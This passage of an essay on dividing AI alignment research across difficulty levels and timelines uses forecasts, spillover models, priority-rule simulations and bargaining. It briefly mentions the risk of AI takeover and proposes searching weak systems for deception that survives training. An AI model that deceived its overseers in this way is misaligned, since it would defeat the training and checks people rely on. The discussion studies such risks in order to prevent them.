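Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how much safety work should assume that roughly human-level AI will arrive soon (within 20 years) rather than later (in 20 to 70 years). At the time, almost everyone thought the later case was much more likely. But if AI comes soon, people will have done less work by the time they need a solution, so with diminishing returns each extra piece of work does more.

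If returns are logarithmic, the value of a little extra work on the early case, relative to the later one, is

(*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ)

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is all the work people will have done by the deadline. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed these ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the less likely case was about three times as valuable. A credence-weighted rule would have given that case only about 18% of the effort.

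In a second model, work attracts more work. Adding 1% to the work done so far on a problem keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. The deadline then stops mattering, and a single ratio replaces the last two, the work already done on the later case divided by the work already done on the early one. The median guess for this ratio was 3, which makes later-case work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-case work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models, and warned that swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the answer. Guesses for the third ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30.

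Growth matters for hard-world agendas too. A researcher who joins a group of five may train several others, whose work would be missing from a measure of this year's output. Training people takes time, so this benefit is larger when the researcher joins early and small if the deadline is close.

### Long projects and short deadlines

Hard-world research tends to be slow, which people often give as a reason to start it first. Whether to start it first depends on when powerful AI is likely to arrive, because postponing a project matters only if AI arrives after the project's original finish date but before its new one.

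Suppose two projects are equally valuable, but one needs two years and the other needs six. A forecast with long timelines might give powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving within two years, 10% within four, 20% within six and 40% within eight. A forecast with short timelines might give 60%, 75%, 80% and 85% for the same periods.

| Forecast and project | Chance of finishing in time if it starts now | If it starts in two years | Cost of the delay (percentage points) |
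|---|---|---|---|
| Long forecast, two-year project | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Long forecast, six-year project | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Short forecast, two-year project | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Short forecast, six-year project | 20% | 15% | 5 |

A field that has to postpone one project should postpone the quick one under the long forecast and the slow one under the short forecast, since the slow project will then probably be too late anyway.

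Forecasts have moved a great deal within a year. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

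Three months later the forecasts jumped, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. The most aggressive forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had given an acceleration this large less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

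Nearly all forecasters over the previous 18 months expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the few who were too optimistic mostly ran AI companies, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Forecasters may be wrong again, in either direction.

Short timelines weaken the case for slow research, but the effect is limited because they also reduce the value of quick research. In the earlier example, with 50 people on a hard agenda and 500 on an easy one, the hard agenda broke even at about 1/37 of the easy one's tractability. If the hard agenda needs six years and the easy one two, the short forecast raises the break-even point to about 1/19. An agenda that certainly can't finish in time is worth nothing, whatever the credences, unless AI labour shortens the work or somebody postpones the deadline.

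Several forecasters want to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, ARC's founder, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause would help the slowest research agendas most. People who think a pause is likely therefore have a reason to keep some theorists working now, since a group that disbands may take years to rebuild.

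People can also give early deadlines too much weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that people should multiply the probability of each timeline by how much their work would achieve in it, but disputes the common view that work achieves more when time is short. For example, success might be more valuable on a longer timeline because the resulting future could be better.

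### Finding out how hard alignment is

Some researchers could try to find out which difficulty level is correct. Their results would be valuable only if they changed what other people do.

Suppose 100 researchers have 75% credence that alignment is hard and 25% that it is easy, and both agendas respond slowly to extra people, with Kitcher's constant *k* at 0.01. The best division puts everyone on the hard agenda and gives a 47.4% chance of success. If ten of them could establish which level is true before the other 90 start, all 90 would join the right agenda and the chance would rise to 59.3%. Those ten would add an average of about 1.2 percentage points each, compared with less than 0.3 for the last person on the hard agenda.

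The ten might fail, leaving the other 90 to work on the hard agenda with a 44.5% chance of success. The study is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of giving an answer. If the answer would come halfway through the time available, the study needs a 32% chance, because the 90 may have spent half their time on the wrong agenda.

This assumes people can switch, but a theorist can't become a good engineer in a week. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that moving a scientist from one method to another always has some drawback, so a community that wants a good division of labor should concentrate on whom it trains and hires. Information about difficulty may therefore be most useful to students and new recruits.

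Evidence also has to be more likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard, or the reverse, to change our credence in either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger thinks it is a close call whether to prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection or what a median human would. He would probably pick Claude, but he is still very worried about future systems. Suppose a model would pass a test of good behaviour 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 85% of the time if it is hard. A pass would lower a 75% credence that alignment is hard only to 74%.

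It would be more useful to look for the failures that pessimists predict, such as deception that survives training, in systems too weak to do harm. If a search would find such a failure in half of the worlds where alignment is hard but only 5% of those where it is easy, a 75% credence that alignment is hard would rise to 97% if the search found one and fall to 61% if it didn't. But the failures people worry about most may not appear until systems are much more capable.

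Knowing that alignment is hard could be valuable even if nobody can solve the hard case, because it might persuade companies or governments to slow down. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) counts evidence of risk among the most promising kinds of technical work for outside groups, along with the methods for measuring AI progress that a pause would need. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon. Evidence meant to support a slowdown has to convince outsiders, who may want something more concrete than a theorist would.

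### When one agenda helps another

Credence-weighted allocation counts each researcher's work toward only one difficulty level. But a method for the hard case may also work in easier ones, and tools developed for an easy case may help people working on a hard one. These spillovers change the best division of researchers even under logarithmic returns, where dividing them by credence would otherwise be exactly right.

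Suppose again that credences are 75% and 25% and there are 100 researchers. If alignment turns out to be easy, each person on the hard agenda counts as a fraction *s* of a person on the easy one. The best number for the hard agenda is then

75 / (1 − *s*)

up to a maximum of 100. When a tenth of the work carries over, the hard agenda should have 83 people. When a quarter carries over, it should have all of them, although the field still gives a 25% chance to the easy case.

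Spillovers from easy work to hard work have the opposite effect. If easy work counts as a fraction *t* of hard work in a hard world, the easy agenda should get 25 / (1 − *t*) people. At *t* = ½ the field should split evenly, and at *t* = ¾ everyone should work on the easy agenda. Wentworth and the commenter disagree about whether research on current models helps with the core problem, which is largely a dispute about *t*. Someone who is 75% confident that alignment is hard could rationally want either 75 people or none on the hard agenda, depending on *t*, which nobody has measured.

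Spillovers also reduce the need to diversify. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that when only one approach can be right and nobody knows which, one project's success tends to go with another's failure. That makes it useful to run both. If each project would help at both difficulty levels, a second one is less valuable as insurance.

Work planned for one deadline can also be useful under another. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a forum post about forecasts, expects projects designed for short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, but thinks that in practice projects designed for long timelines are less useful if AI arrives sooner. This favours quick research a little more than the table of projects does.

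Some spillovers are harmful. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises a dispute about alignment work on current kinds of models. Critics think this work won't scale to superintelligence, that companies need it before they can release a product, and that it makes an early, alarming failure less likely. On this view, it speeds up AI and hides evidence that alignment is hard, so *t* could be negative. Defenders reply that it teaches people a lot and should at least let them safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, which would help with the next round of research.

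Work on little-explored approaches can also help people who follow it up. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) gives an example from chemistry, in which one group made new building blocks for DNA, another put them into a strand, and a third studied the result by computer. Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists moving over a landscape in which each point was a research approach and its height was the importance of what the approach would reveal. Scientists who followed others did worse than those who ignored everyone else. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had tried, did far better than either group and made followers more productive when the two were mixed.

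This supports giving unusual agendas more credit than their own results would justify. But the simulated scientists learn how important an approach is as soon as they try it. When an agenda for worlds where alignment is hard lacks that feedback, a maverick could work on it for years without knowing whether they were getting closer to something important, and followers wouldn't know whether to join them.

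### When researchers choose for themselves

Alignment researchers mostly choose their own agendas or choose employers who set agendas for them. They differ in their beliefs and skills, and either difference can make the field's overall division of research depart from the average credence in each difficulty level.

Suppose 100 people all have 75% credence that alignment is hard, and each can work on an agenda for the hard case or one for the easy case. Twenty are equally productive on both, and the other 80 are only a tenth as productive on the hard agenda as on the easy one. If each person picks the agenda with the higher product of credence and productivity, the 20 choose the hard agenda. The other 80 choose the easy one, because they get 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for the hard agenda and 0.25 for the easy one. Only 20% of people then work on the hard case even though everyone has 75% credence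 in it, and this happens without anyone making a mistake or avoiding anything.

With constant returns, this is also the best division. With logarithmic returns, ten of the 80 should move to the hard agenda, because otherwise too little work would be done on it. Lower productivity on the hard agenda matters here because it varies between people, whereas in the earlier logarithmic examples it was the same for everyone and made no difference.

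Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on how much of one kind of work a person gives up to do the other. Someone who is better than a colleague at both kinds should still take the easy agenda if their lead there is larger.

Differences in belief can have even larger effects. Suppose 30 people have 96% credence in the hard case and 70 have 66%, for an average of 75%. Each joins whichever agenda seems better, without considering how crowded it is. If work on the two agendas is equally productive, all 100 choose the hard-case agenda, because everyone is above 50%. If work on the hard-case agenda is a quarter as productive, only the 30 people above 80% choose it. If it is a thirtieth as productive, nobody does. How many choose the hard-case agenda depends on how many people are above the threshold, which can't be determined from the average credence alone.

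Disagreement can be useful because it keeps people from all making the same choice. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists may choose different methods because they disagree about which is best, even if each wants only the truth. But they may instead agree on the wrong answer.

One person's choice of job may also change the total less than it seems. Halberstadt argues that if a safety-minded engineer turns down an alignment job at a leading AI company, someone just as able but less concerned about safety will take it. The first engineer's effect is then the difference between the two people's work. This would make company headcounts a poor guide to what one more applicant adds, and could favour independent agendas where nobody else would fill the place. Halberstadt concludes instead that concerned people should take the company jobs and steer the work towards research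 that might work on superintelligence.

### Competing for credit

Scientists also want recognition, and under the priority rule nearly all of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way to allocate scientists among projects. As more scientists join the most promising project, competition for the credit grows, and newcomers do better on a less promising project where they have a good chance of being first. Strevens argues that the rule works especially well when later successes add little to the first.

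In Strevens's comparison, the priority rule sends more people to the most promising project than a scheme that pays scientists for their marginal contribution. This concentration helps if both projects could succeed, because a second success would be partly wasted. It does not help with difficulty levels, since only one can be true. With credences of 75% and 25% and *k* at 0.05 for both agendas, 100 people each seeking the best chance of a prize would split into about 85 on the hard agenda and 15 on the easy one. That gives an 87.1% chance of success, compared with 92.9% for the best division, which is 61 and 39.

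Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that scientists tend to credit whoever they first hear of, who may not have made the discovery first. Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but almost nobody noticed, and John Bell became known for finding it again in 1964. If well-connected people collect the credit, others have less reason to explore neglected problems, so the priority rule can push scientists away from the best division of labor. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that the rule discourages people from checking each other's results, which would be a serious fault in research meant to make AI safe.

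Incentives in alignment may favour easier work. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) complains that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research, and thanks people who took the risk of doing it and did not succeed. A researcher who posts as Buck replied that ARC's work was a good bet, but that trying to understand models' internal workings had probably been bad for the field because of what those researchers could have done instead. So even people who want more ambitious research can disagree about which agendas are worth pursuing.

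The scientists in Strevens's model need to know how many others are working on each project and how likely it is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt both assumptions. They ran simulations that limited which other scientists each one could see. They also ran some in which 500 scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how easy each project was. The two projects' true easiness values were 0.02 and 0.03, and the scientists' estimates were right on average. With a typical error of 0.005, 1% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, and with a typical error of 0.02, 7% did. With the larger error, the share rose to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other.

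In every case with 500 scientists, too many chose the easier project. In a community of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one instead. The technical safety field has hundreds of people, so the first result may be more relevant, but the model is too simple to give an exact figure. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that adding the priority rule would make the problem worse, perhaps leaving nobody on a project with a low chance of success.

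Better communication would correct some of these errors but might create others. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) describes simulations by the philosopher Zollman in which scientists tested two hypotheses and shared their results. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person heard only from two neighbours, reached the truth more often than groups where everyone heard from everyone. The fully connected groups were about five times as fast when they got it right. A field might reasonably choose speed if it has only a year or two left, and protect a few isolated groups if it has decades.

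### Proportional shares as a compromise

Alignment researchers might decide that they can't estimate marginal returns well enough to use them, because they disagree about difficulty, nobody has measured tractability or spillovers, and forecasts change every few months. Dividing research by credence in each difficulty level then looks more attractive, because people with different views could accept it as a rule.

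A group that divides research by credence would need to agree on far fewer numbers than one that divides it by marginal returns. Each member states a credence for each difficulty level, and the average for each level becomes its share of the research. People who want to avoid the hard case can't do so by calling it intractable, because tractability isn't in the formula. This removes one of the easiest ways for motivated reasoning to affect the split.

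The rule also doesn't depend on how finely people divide the scale. If they split a 75% hard case into two levels with 40% and 35%, the two still get 75 of every 100 researchers between them. Under the formula for square-root returns, with the other 25% on the easy case, the same split would cut the hard case's total from 90 to 82. Since the boundaries on Martin's scale are somewhat arbitrary, it helps that people using the rule have no reason to argue about them.

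There is a deeper argument from bargaining. Think of each difficulty level as a party that wants as many researchers as possible and has bargaining power equal to its credence. In the standard solution, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. If they would get nothing without a deal, this is the same as maximising

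*c*₁ log *x*₁ + *c*₂ log *x*₂ + …

and each party gets a share equal to its credence. The logarithm comes from the bargain, so returns to research don't have to be logarithmic. The shares are the same if every party's gains grow with the square root of its headcount, and they don't change if one agenda's researchers are less productive than another's.

A bargain also allows trades. Advocates for the hard view could exchange an engineer for a theorist, and both agendas would gain. Advocates for the view that alignment is solved by default could spend their 5% on preventing misuse or trade it for something else. Negotiations would then start from proportional shares, and the final headcounts might be quite different.

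The parties might not need to bargain over everything. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) describes an exercise in which two people with opposing views exchanged private statements and revised them until neither wanted to change anything more. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions moved much closer. A whole field is harder to reconcile than two people who enjoy arguing with each other, but trying the same exercise before dividing anything would take little effort.

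Averaging stated credences lets someone with 60% credence in the hard case say 100% to get more people working on it. If members instead bargained over real resources, each controlling an equal share of the budget, nobody would gain by exaggerating. But they would then spend their shares where they thought the money would do the most good, so the overall allocation would again depend on their views about tractability.

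Research funders have faced related problems. The economist Ottaviani has studied how to divide budgets proportionally among research fields, and discusses the distortions that arise when universities accept the same fraction of applicants to every degree programme, or when journals accept the same fraction of papers from every sub-field. So a rule that treats groups evenly can still allocate resources badly among them.

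That is the main objection to the compromise. It is fair to the views people hold, but the research is meant to benefit the people themselves. If alignment fails, supporters of the hard case won't be consoled by having had 75 researchers. A division that gave them 40 and a better chance of success would be better for them too, if they could be persuaded that the chance was better.

Proportional shares aren't even the safest choice for a field that doesn't know how tractable the hard case is. The earlier table compared five values of *k* for the hard agenda, from one that matched its rival to one that made it almost hopeless. With credences of 75% and 25%, putting 75 people on the hard agenda fell short of the best division by up to 6.4 percentage points. Putting 58 there would fall short by no more than about 2.5 points in any of those five cases. But supporters of the hard case would have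 to accept 17 fewer people than proportional shares would give them, and they might well refuse.
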